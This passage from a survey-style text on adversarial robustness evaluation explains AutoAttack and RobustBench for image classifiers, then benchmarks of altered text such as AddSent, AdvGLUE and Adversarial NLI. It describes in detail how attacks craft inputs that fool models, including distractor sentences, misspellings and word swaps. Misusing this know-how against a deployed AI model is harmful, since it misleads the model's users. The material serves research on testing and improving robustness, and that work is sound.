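That other loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is a fraction:

DLR = −(*z_y* − max over *i* ≠ *y* of *zᵢ*) / (*z*₍₁₎ − *z*₍₃₎)

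The *z*'s are the model's scores, where *z*₍₁₎ is the highest and *z*₍₃₎ the third-highest. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 for scores of 500, 300 and 100. The loss is positive only when the model's answer is wrong.

Croce and Hein wrote Auto-PGD to adjust the step size during the attack. It starts with steps as large as the whole permitted range, which for CIFAR-10 means 16 colour levels. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the moves since the last check increased the loss, or if it left the step size unchanged at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving it returns to the best picture found so far, so the search starts wide and becomes local.

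Changing the attack's loss function lowered robust accuracy more than adjusting its step size did. Across 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, the most consistently strong version of ordinary PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with DLR loss. Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size during the attack, lowered these averages to 54.00% and 48.53%.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

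AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order:

| Attack | What it searches for | Most it spends on one picture |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong label | 100 gradient steps |
| Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR | Nine particular wrong labels, one at a time | 9 × 100 gradient steps |
| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that produces each of nine wrong labels | 9 × 100 gradient steps |
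| Square Attack | Any wrong label, by random trial without gradients | 5,000 queries |

A picture that the model still classifies correctly after all four attacks has been through 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries, each of which returns the model's scores for one trial picture. These figures come from the detailed specification, which does not match the introduction to Croce and Hein's paper, where five restarts are mentioned for the gradient attacks. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong labels for each picture, so the targeted attacks try them all. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they try only the nine wrong labels that score highest on the unaltered picture.

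Each attack runs only on pictures that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. In Croce and Hein's results, Mądry's resistant network labels 8,714 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. The cross-entropy attack alone fools it on 4,239 of those, so the harness can discard almost half of them after at most 100 steps each. The other three attacks fool it on only 71 more. The remaining 4,404 pictures give the network its robust accuracy of 44.04%. Running all four attacks on them takes about 8.4 million gradient steps and 22 million queries, so resistant models take more computation to test.

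For that network, the later attacks hardly seem worth the cost. For other defences they are essential, as the robust accuracies under each attack separately show:

| Defence (CIFAR-10) | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's resistant network | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Neural level sets | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
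| Replacement for the usual training loss | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Against k-winners-take-all, FAB did not fool the network on any image, and Square Attack, which uses random search, did better than either form of Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss was the most dependable of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any deterministic network, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on at least one.

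Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 image classifiers with published defences, mostly from papers at leading conferences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. In the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which had been obtained using 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 gradient steps per image. The published figures were often too high because researchers had attacked their own defences badly, and a modest standard attack could show this.

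AutoAttack's inventors proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, and stronger attacks are possible. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of robustness evaluation, reports that a later attack, margin decomposition, outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### What RobustBench refuses to list

A standard attack is informative only about models on which it can search effectively for adversarial inputs. RobustBench therefore accepts a classifier only if its gradients are generally nonzero, it always gives the same output for the same image, and it does not solve an optimisation problem for each prediction.

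If Finch's makers added a step that rounds colour values coarsely, a tiny change to a picture would usually have no effect on Finch's scores. The gradient would be zero almost everywhere, so the first three attacks would be useless. Thermometer encoding, the defence that RobustML listed at a self-reported 79%, rounds values in this way. Random noise inside a model makes each gradient calculation come out differently. It also makes robust accuracy harder to define, since the model may label a picture correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If a model contains an optimisation loop, calculating the gradient takes a great deal of computation or is very difficult.

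An entry also needs a public paper describing its method, and its makers must share the model's weights with the maintainers but need not publish them. The maintainers may temporarily list a model using its makers' own AutoAttack result, marked as unverified.

These rules exclude whole families of defences, so the top entry is only the most robust model of a kind AutoAttack can test. Croce and colleagues admit that this may bias the leaderboard. They argue that testing an excluded defence requires an attack designed for it by hand, which takes a lot of time and which nobody knows how to standardise. They would rather publish reliable figures for some defences than inflated ones for all, and they promise to relax the rules when reliable standard tests appear.

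Experience with randomised defences mostly supports the maintainers' criticism. Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to such models by averaging 20 gradient calculations at every step of Auto-PGD. In all nine evaluations, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure. The gap was more than 10 points in seven of them, including one where accuracy fell from 40.8% to 18.2%. Talluri describes how the apparent robustness of diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean each picture before classification, also fell sharply when attackers calculated the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly. The maintainers exclude defences with provable guarantees from their criticism, although some of these depend on randomness.

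Under this policy, a real advance that broke the rules would be hard to recognise. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaced the final layer of several leading networks with one that compares a picture's internal representation with typical representations of each class. For the strongest CIFAR-10 network, this raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4%, higher than any entry on RobustBench, and lowered standard accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. But the new layer's output jumps as the picture changes, and Wang warns that testing it with ordinary gradient attacks would overstate its robustness.

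Wang therefore built smooth substitutes for the model, attacked those, and tested the altered pictures on the real model. Wang also ran Square Attack. This procedure is sensible, but it relies partly on transferred attacks, and a better substitute might lower the 76.4%. The new layer also uses information from all the pictures in a batch, so the prediction for one picture can depend on the others. RobustBench's definition of robust accuracy does not really cover that case.

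On balance, the maintainers' policy seems right for a ranked table. An unranked list of excluded defences, with any attacks outsiders have tried on them, would also be useful, although judging by RobustML's history, outsiders would probably not update it often.

### Warnings and outside attacks

Even among permitted models, AutoAttack sometimes overestimates robustness. Square Attack can reveal some of these cases. It uses less information than the gradient attacks, so it should find few adversarial examples that they missed. If it finds many, the gradients were probably misleading. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result, and RobustBench marks the entry as potentially unreliable.

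The idea for the warning came from k-winners-take-all, a defence whose output changes discontinuously. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, with Square Attack accounting for more than 10 points of the drop. Croce and colleagues then lowered it to 7.40% by running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one. On the current CIFAR-10 table, 31 of the 98 defended models have "Unknown" in the warning column, so the absence of a warning does not always mean there is no problem.

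The maintainers also invite outsiders to attack listed models by any method. If an attack lowers a model's accuracy below the AutoAttack result, RobustBench records the lower figure in a separate column and uses that column for the ranking. This has changed the top of the table. MeanSparse, an operation added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals, seemed to set a record under AutoAttack. Someone then attacked it with Auto-PGD and backward pass differentiable approximation, a technique that substitutes a smooth approximation for the parts that obstruct the gradient.

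| Underlying network | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, outside attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases an apparent gain of 1 to 2 points became a loss. MeanSparse dropped to second place on CIFAR-10, and RobustBench shows the same change of order on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack had not raised a warning for any of these entries. The warning depends on Square Attack outperforming the gradient attacks, so it cannot reveal a weakness that all four attacks miss.

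The outside attackers needed the full model. Without its weights, the 75.28% would still stand as the record.

### Ten thousand pictures, from 0% to 73.71%

The network at the bottom of the CIFAR-10 table, which had ordinary training, labels 94.78% of the test pictures correctly, but 0.0% under AutoAttack. Several defences just above it hardly do better. One from 2020, manifold regularisation, falls from 90.84% to 1.35%. Another, whose own paper gives a robust accuracy of 32.32%, falls from 89.16% to 0.28%.

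The best entries have improved slowly but steadily. The table below lists the best entry from selected years, with the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated for it. A copy of RobustBench from late 2020 confirms that the record was then 65.87%.

| Year of the paper | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.1 points |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 30.2 points |
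| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 25.2 points |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | 25.7 points |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 22.2 points |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 points |

People often cite 75.28% as the best result, but that is the MeanSparse figure from before the outside attack. The table has no entries from papers later than 2024, which may mean that progress has stalled or only that fewer people now work on this benchmark.

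The leading entries still use adversarial training, the method of Mądry's group, but with larger networks and more data. The top entry was trained on 300 million computer-generated pictures, or 6,000 for each of the 50,000 real ones in CIFAR-10's training set. RobustBench's column for extra training data does not count generated pictures, so an entry marked as using no extra data may have been trained on thousands of times more pictures than CIFAR-10 contains.

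Scaling up further will probably not take robust accuracy to 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on CIFAR-10 which found that robust accuracy rises with network size and data but levels off near 90%. Part of the reason is that some of the altered pictures fool people as well. The correct answer for those pictures is no longer certain, so the 8-step limit allows slightly too much change, and a model that "fails" on them hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

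Zimmerli and colleagues' own study covers 36 ImageNet models, whose makers had trained them on anything from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The group measured the share of correctly labelled pictures that each model got wrong after an alteration, such as a geometric pattern laid over the picture, a corruption or a change of artistic style. This failure rate fell with the amount of training data *n* roughly as

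failure rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀ *n*

The formula gives a failure rate of about 36% for the smallest dataset and 23% for the largest, which is over 18,000 times bigger. Halving the 23% rate would take another 4,000-fold increase in data. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in data, but larger models also tended to have more data, so the two effects are hard to separate. Data quality mattered too. DINOv2, trained on a carefully selected collection, had the lowest failure rate at 10.3%, and models with about 155 times as much data nearly matched it. The study did not use a gradient search against the model to produce these alterations, so its results are more informative about unusual pictures than about AutoAttack scores.

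On ImageNet, larger models and datasets have also greatly improved accuracy under AutoAttack. Wang (2024) reports in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* that a very large network trained on about a billion images beat the earlier ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points. The levelling-off on CIFAR-10 may therefore be partly due to the benchmark itself, whose images are tiny and sometimes ambiguous.

A single robust accuracy figure also hides differences between classes, which Croce and colleagues found were large. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks did especially badly on deer, while those trained against ℓ2 attacks did not. A high score shows robustness only to the kind of change the leaderboard tests. Talluri cites a benchmark that tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models. Under the worst of these attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

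### The corruption leaderboards

RobustBench has separate leaderboards for common corruptions such as blur and noise. A model's score is its average accuracy across all corruption types and severity levels. The corruptions can be plainly visible, unlike the changes in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tests.

These leaderboards started small, with 15 models for CIFAR-10, four for CIFAR-100 and seven for ImageNet in Croce and colleagues' 2021 paper, compared with 63 on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Croce and colleagues also publish the CIFAR-10 results for each corruption and severity, which are more useful than the average to someone who expects fog but not motion blur, for example.

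The maintainers have the models' weights, so they could also test the attack-resistant models on corrupted pictures. These models tended to do considerably better than an ordinary one, particularly those trained against ℓ2 attacks. This conflicts with Laugros's conclusion that robustness to attacks and robustness to corruption are independent. Training against attacks may help with corruption more than the reverse, since Goodfellow's digit classifier gained almost no resistance to attacks from training on random noise.

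### What resistance costs on ordinary pictures

Someone deciding whether to use a resistant model needs to know how much less accurate it is than an ordinary one on unaltered pictures. The difference was 7.9 points for the two networks of the same design from Mądry's group.

RobustBench includes only one ordinary network for comparison on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) aimed to calculate how much accuracy on unmodified images is lost by all 186 defended models on four RobustBench leaderboards, using several baselines. Some came from Papers with Code, a site that collected published benchmark results: the best ordinary model, the median one, the median of the top ten, and the best one available by the year of the defence. Bunzel calculated the all-time figures both with and without models that had used extra training data. Another baseline was an ordinary model with the same architecture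 as the defended one, or a similar architecture where no published figure existed.

The average costs, in percentage points, were:

| Leaderboard | Defended models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the median ordinary model | Against the same or a similar architecture | Exact architecture matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) |
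| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) |

The best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 scores 99.50%. A company that doesn't expect attacks could use something like it, so 12 points is a fair estimate of how much accuracy it would lose by choosing an average defended model. But part of that difference comes from better architectures, not from resisting attacks. The matched figures are closer to the effect of the training method, and for CIFAR-10 they agree well with the 7.9 points from Mądry's group.

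Matching by year made almost no difference, because the best ordinary models appeared early. The CIFAR-10 record has stood at 99.50% since 2020.

The matching of architectures is the weak point. Bunzel found a match for 184 models, but 94 of those matches are only approximate. WideResNet-70-16, for example, has no published ordinary score, so Bunzel used the score of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. Bunzel also seems to have made a mistake on CIFAR-100. The leading defended model there has a standard accuracy of 75.13%, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its match, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That is exactly the score of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and the defended model is less than 6 points below that. The average of 17.47 is therefore probably too high. The 13.96 from exact matches is more believable, though it is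 based on only ten models.

Even exact architecture matches are not controlled comparisons, because the baseline scores come from different papers and code collections, where the same architecture may have been trained differently. For instance, Bunzel uses 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench's own copy scores 94.78%. A defended network of that design with a standard accuracy of 92.44% is therefore 3.6 points below Bunzel's baseline but 2.3 below RobustBench's. Some of the paper's captions also contradict its results. One gives 64% as the highest robust accuracy on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, but the paper reports 75.28% for MeanSparse, which Bunzel calls the most robust model because the study uses only the AutoAttack column.

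The main finding is still that no defended model on any of the four leaderboards matched the best ordinary one in standard accuracy. Only two beat the baseline for their architecture, both narrowly. The ten most robust models were on average 5.85 points behind the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 and 13.06 points behind on ImageNet. The gap has narrowed over time, though. On ImageNet, the average standard accuracy of new defended models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, while that of the best ordinary model rose only from 87.54% to 91.00%.

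Combining two networks can further reduce the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. MixedNUTS, which blends the outputs of an accurate network and a resistant one, has a standard accuracy of 83.08% and a robust accuracy of 41.80% in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table. The single network at the top of that table scores 75.22% and 42.66%. MixedNUTS thus gains almost eight points of standard accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. Many users would accept that exchange, but MixedNUTS is two rows below the top network because the table is ranked by robust accuracy alone.

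## Building altered text tests

An attack can slightly change every pixel in a photograph of a dog and leave the dog recognisable, but replacing one word in a text can reverse the verdict of a review or change the answer to a question. Anyone who alters a text therefore has to confirm that the original answer still holds. Because words are discrete, an attacker also can't move "good" a few per cent of the way towards "bad", so the gradient steps that AutoAttack takes on pixels don't carry over directly.

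*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) describes two opposite kinds of failure. An image classifier that mislabels a slightly altered image of a dog is too sensitive, because it treats two inputs with the same meaning as different. A reading system can be too stable. If it mainly matches words, it may treat "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as equivalent, although they state different facts.

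Some examples have no settled answer even before they are altered, and altering them makes their labels even harder to defend. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, ask whether eating a burrito entails eating a sandwich, and cite a study that found that 20% of the examples in several inference datasets were significantly ambiguous.

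### Adding a distracting sentence

Jia and Liang altered SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. Their method keeps the original wording of the paragraph, question and answer, and ends the paragraph with one new sentence that resembles an answer to the question but isn't one.

The main version, AddSent, makes this sentence in four steps. Suppose the question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

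1. Software swaps names and numbers for similar ones, and nouns and adjectives for their opposites. The result is "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" An answer to this new question should not contradict the answer to the old one.
2. The software picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a list of 26 types. Here it picks "Central Park".
3. About 50 grammar rules turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
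4. Five crowd workers each correct the statement. Three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or incompatible with the original answer.

AddSent then tries each surviving version on the model under test and keeps the one that causes the worst answer. A simpler variant, AddOneSent, adds a randomly chosen approved sentence without querying the model. AddAny doesn't require grammatical text or human checks. It starts with ten random words and replaces them one at a time, using the model's answer probabilities to choose each replacement. This can take thousands of queries per question.

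Jia and Liang tested 16 published models on 1,000 questions and scored them by F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. The models averaged 75.4 on the original questions, 46.6 under AddOneSent and 36.4 under AddSent. AddAny, which they ran on four of the models, lowered those models' average from 75.7 to 6.7. When AddSent turned a right answer from one of those four models into a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

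People did much better than the models, but their score still fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent and to 89.2 under AddOneSent. Most of the larger drop comes from AddSent's scoring, which takes the worst result over up to five versions of a question, and people who answer five times will occasionally make a mistake. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the items that one model got wrong. The added sentence could pass as a real answer to the question in only one of them, because the software had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

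Jia and Liang put their code, data and experiments on CodaLab and released scripts that run AddSent on any SQuAD system. For their own results, they ran code that the models' developers had published.

Developers can also train against a public recipe. Jia and Liang retrained one model on paragraphs with such sentences added, and its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the list of fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and a few familiar names.

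### AdvGLUE: fourteen attacks and a human check

By 2021, models had approached or passed human scores on all nine tasks of GLUE, a widely used collection of English-language tests. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built an altered version, AdvGLUE, from five of the tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether two questions ask the same thing, and three forms of inference. They used 14 attacks and existing adversarial datasets:

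| Kind | Sources | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed words | TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO, CompAttack | "hu ge" for "huge" |
| Reworded sentences | SCPN, T3, AdvFever | A paraphrase with a different sentence structure |
| Added distractions | StressTest, CheckList | "and true is true", or a random web address |
| Items from people or their templates | CheckList, StressTest, Adversarial NLI, Adversarial SQuAD | "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying." |

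The word attacks differ mainly in where they find replacements. TextBugger misspells the words that most affect the model's answer. TextFooler replaces them with near-synonyms, BERT-ATTACK with words that BERT predicts in their place, and SememePSO with related words from a database of meanings. CompAttack combines these approaches.

AdvGLUE is a fixed set, so its makers had to attack stand-ins for the models that people would later submit. They used BERT, RoBERTa (a stronger model of the same general type) and a group of RoBERTa models. They kept an altered item only if all three stand-ins got it wrong. They then dropped items in which an attack had changed more than 15% of the words. For reworded sentences, they kept those that an automatic measure rated closest to the original.

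Five crowd workers, who had each scored at least 85% on a training test, labelled each remaining item. An item was kept if at least four of the five agreed on a label and that label matched the original.

Wang and colleagues report that around 90% of the generated items changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Their own breakdown gives a different picture. Averaged over the five tasks, this is what happened to every 100 successful word-level attacks:

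| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| Did not fool the other stand-in models | 54.6 |
| Changed too many words | 25.9 |
| Annotators disagreed about the label | 7.7 |
| Annotators agreed on a different label | 4.6 |
| Accepted | 7.2 |

Automatic filters rejected about 80 of every 100 items before annotators saw them, and many of those items may have been valid. Annotators rejected nearly two-thirds of the remaining items, so a test that relied on the filters alone would have consisted mostly of items with wrong or disputed answers.

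Some doubtful items still got through. One of the group's published examples pairs two questions that both ask which people you have never met have most influenced your life. SememePSO changed "influenced" to "infected" in one of them, but the official answer is still "equivalent". A model that answers "not equivalent" loses a mark, although many readers would agree with it. Wang and colleagues did not put the distractions and the human-written items through the five-person check, because they considered them valid by definition or already checked. These make up 1,760 of the 4,978 test items.

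The group published about a tenth of the data and kept the rest hidden. To get a score, participants had to upload their model to CodaLab, which ran it on the hidden items and returned a report broken down by type of attack. However, about 85% of the hidden items are altered versions of examples in GLUE's public development sets, and they keep the original labels. Training on those sets would therefore expose a model to very similar sentences with the right answers attached.

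These were the average scores in 2021, when the models in the table were among the strongest available. The last four rows show models trained with methods meant to make them more robust.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | 52.08 |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 | 51.47 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | 41.23 |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 | 33.57 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 | 32.65 |
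| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 | 31.81 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 | 55.41 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 | 38.91 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 | 41.81 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 | 43.02 |

The special training methods made little difference. SMART raised RoBERTa's AdvGLUE score by 3.5 points and lowered BERT's by 3.4. The type of attack mattered far more. DeBERTa got 74.87% of the misspelled items right, 47.22% of those with distractions, and 22.80% of those from Adversarial NLI.

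The differences in the table are much less comparable to RobustBench's gaps than they look. RobustBench attacks every test picture and counts those that the model still classifies correctly. AdvGLUE's machine-made word changes and rewordings include only attacks that worked on three stand-in models. For film reviews, a typical automatic attack produced an acceptable item from only about 6.5% of the reviews that the stand-ins had labelled correctly. BERT's 33.68 therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could make it fail on two-thirds of ordinary sentences. The GLUE column also covers the whole development sets, not just the sentences that the attacks altered, and the human-written items have no GLUE original.

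### Writing items against a live model

A person can also write a new item from scratch while a model answers. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) showed crowd workers a short passage and a target label (definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither). The worker wrote a statement that fit the label, and the model immediately returned its probabilities for the three labels. If the model predicted the target label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.

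When the model got an example wrong, two other people checked whether the writer's label was justified, and a third broke ties. The test sets contain only model errors that passed this check. After each round, the group trained a stronger model, partly on the new data, and repeated the process.

| Round | Model to fool | Apparent error rate | Confirmed error rate | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
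| 1 | BERT | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Group of RoBERTa models | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 |
| 3 | Stronger RoBERTa group, more varied passages | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 |

In the later rounds, the extra readers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors. Without their check, many answers that were right or at least arguable would have been marked wrong. The check seems to have worked well, since a linguist who examined 500 items per round flagged only 3–4% as ambiguous or debatable.

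A RoBERTa model trained on all three rounds plus the usual datasets scored 92.6% on SNLI, a standard inference test, but 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three rounds, where guessing would score about 33%. Nie and colleagues also trained a version on the statements alone, and it scored 46.3% and 42.8% on the last two rounds. The full model therefore gained almost nothing from the passages in those rounds, so its scores there are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem.

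Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, report on four tasks for which people wrote items this way on the Dynabench site:

| Task | Confirmed model errors | Examples | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 43.9% | 41,255 | 4 |
| Sentiment | 35.0% | 19,975 | 3 |
| Question answering | 33.7% | 36,406 | 2 |
| Inference | 33.2% | 170,294 | 4 |

Kiela and colleagues warn that these rates may not be comparable across tasks, because the models and the writing interfaces differed. The inference figure is also hard to reconcile with the overall 9.52% that Nie and colleagues reported for the first three rounds, even though the two figures cover nearly all the same examples. The two groups must have counted differently.

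For the sentiment task, people who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied language than people who wrote from scratch. For the hate speech task, the organisers hired and trained analysts. For about half the entries in the last three rounds, the analysts also made a minimal edit that reversed the correct label. These pairs reveal overly stable models, because a model that gives the same answer to both versions must be wrong about one of them.

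Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and checking an Adversarial NLI example at close to $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, a similar dataset. They expected the cost to rise as models became harder to fool, but hoped the resulting tests would stay useful for longer.

### Typing errors and unchanged predictions

Dynaboard, which ran the models people uploaded to Dynabench, altered its test sets automatically, with no human check. A program called TextFlint made seven kinds of change: keyboard slips, other typing errors, misspellings, errors typical of scanned text, and changes to punctuation, capital letters and contractions. Ma and colleagues also mention paraphrases, but the closest thing to a paraphrase in their detailed list is the change to contractions.

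The platform ran each model on the original and the altered text and reported the percentage of predictions that stayed the same. This measure is easy to compute and doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it rewards consistency even when the model is wrong. For example, a model that labels both "bad restaurant" and "baaaad restuarant" as positive scores higher on that pair than a model that labels only the misspelled version correctly.

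Take 100 reviews, half of them positive, and two imaginary classifiers. One always answers "positive", and the other reads the review.

| | Always "positive" | Reads the review |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after the typing errors | 50 | 80 |
| Right before, wrong after | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong before, right after | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong before and after | 50 | 8 |
| **Unchanged predictions** | **100%** | **88%** |
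| **Correct on altered reviews** | **50%** | **82%** |

In Ma and colleagues' results, some less accurate systems scored higher for robustness than more accurate ones. On inference, a baseline that always gave the same label scored 100 for robustness with an F1 of 32.41, while DeBERTa, the most accurate model, scored 75.70 with an F1 of 69.54. FastText, a much simpler text classifier, scored 69.14 for robustness and BERT scored 66.38, although FastText's F1 was less than half of BERT's and slightly below the baseline's. In question answering, a program that always returned the entire paragraph also scored higher for robustness than DeBERTa.

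Dynaboard's overall ranking gave accuracy half the weight, so none of these baselines came near the top. But sorting the table by robustness alone would have put the baseline that always gives the same answer in first place. Since the platform had the correct labels, it could have published accuracy on the altered text beside the share of unchanged predictions.

### Items built against older models

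If two models each get 90 of 100 items right but fail on different ones, a test made of the first model's ten errors gives it 0% and the second model 100%, even though they are equally good. Bowman and Dahl raise this objection against adversarial datasets in general. A new model can top the leaderboard by making fewer errors than the model attacked to build the test, or simply by making different ones. They point out that a developer could even aim for different errors by avoiding the attacked model's training data. Such a test can also leave out whole areas of language that the attacked model handled well, so nobody would notice if a new model handled them badly.

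Nie and colleagues' results show the effect clearly. Both models below had trained only on SNLI and MNLI.

| | MNLI | Round 1, against BERT | Round 2, against RoBERTa | Round 3, against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

BERT scores zero on round 1 because writers had to fool that same model to create the round's examples. RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on the ordinary test and much higher on round 1, but lower on the two rounds that people wrote to fool RoBERTa models.

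Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the problem more systematically. They used an algorithm to filter out the items in four existing datasets that were easy for a chosen model, repeating this with 18 different models. Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest model.

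However, the models' ranking depended heavily on which model had done the filtering, and models built on the same base as the filtering model did disproportionately badly. Items on which annotators had disagreed were also overrepresented in the filtered set. Some of the changes in ranking are noise, because when every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few items can decide the order. Phang and colleagues found similar but less conclusive evidence in Adversarial NLI and in AdversarialQA, a question-answering set that people wrote to fool live models. They filtered texts without altering them, so their figures don't transfer directly to AdvGLUE, but AdvGLUE selects its items in much the same way.

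Wang and colleagues reply that they kept only items that fooled several models, which should expose weaknesses that models share. They cite ELECTRA, which was trained on different data from RoBERTa and still scored 8.5 points below it on AdvGLUE. This evidence is weaker than the average suggests, because ELECTRA matched or beat RoBERTa on three of the five tasks and did far worse than guessing on the other two. On one of those two, a two-way choice, it scored 23.03%, so reversing all its answers would have given 77%. A result that strange could come from mixed-up labels, and it needs checking before it can support an argument. T5 scored below RoBERTa on GLUE but 6.6 points above it on AdvGLUE, as we would expect if the objection were right.

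How well an altered text carries over to other models also depends on how people made it. Jia and Liang reused items they had built against one model to test others. These are the results for BiDAF, a reading model that scored 75.5 on the original questions:

| Model that the attack targeted | AddSent | AddAny |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF itself | 34.3 | 4.8 |
| A group of BiDAF models | 38.3 | 25.0 |
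| Match-LSTM, a different design | 40.3 | 57.1 |

The fluent AddSent sentences lowered a model's score nearly as much when they had been made for a different model. The AddAny strings of random words, which came from a much longer search against one particular model, lost most of their effect on a model with a different design. A fixed test of AddSent items would therefore give a fairly good idea of how BiDAF does under a direct AddSent attack, but a fixed test of AddAny items would overstate its score under a direct AddAny attack by about 50 points.

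Kiela and colleagues propose having writers work against several models with different designs, and did so for their fourth round of inference items. They also advise testing on all earlier rounds and on good standard test sets, so that progress on the newest items doesn't hide a loss elsewhere. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee today's hard items will be a fair test of future models.

Attacking each submission afresh, as the full AddSent does with a handful of queries, removes most of the problem. Bowman and Dahl suggest a similar approach with human writers, in which a periodic competition measures, for each of several systems, how hard it is to find valid items that the system gets wrong. Every model is then tested on items aimed at its own weaknesses. But people have to write and check a new set for each model, which is difficult for a leaderboard that accepts submissions all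 year.

### Recent language models

The scores from 2017 to 2021 come from systems far weaker than those of 2026, so they don't show how current models would do. Even GPT-3, which was unusually large for 2020, barely beat random guessing on Adversarial NLI when given only a few examples of the task.

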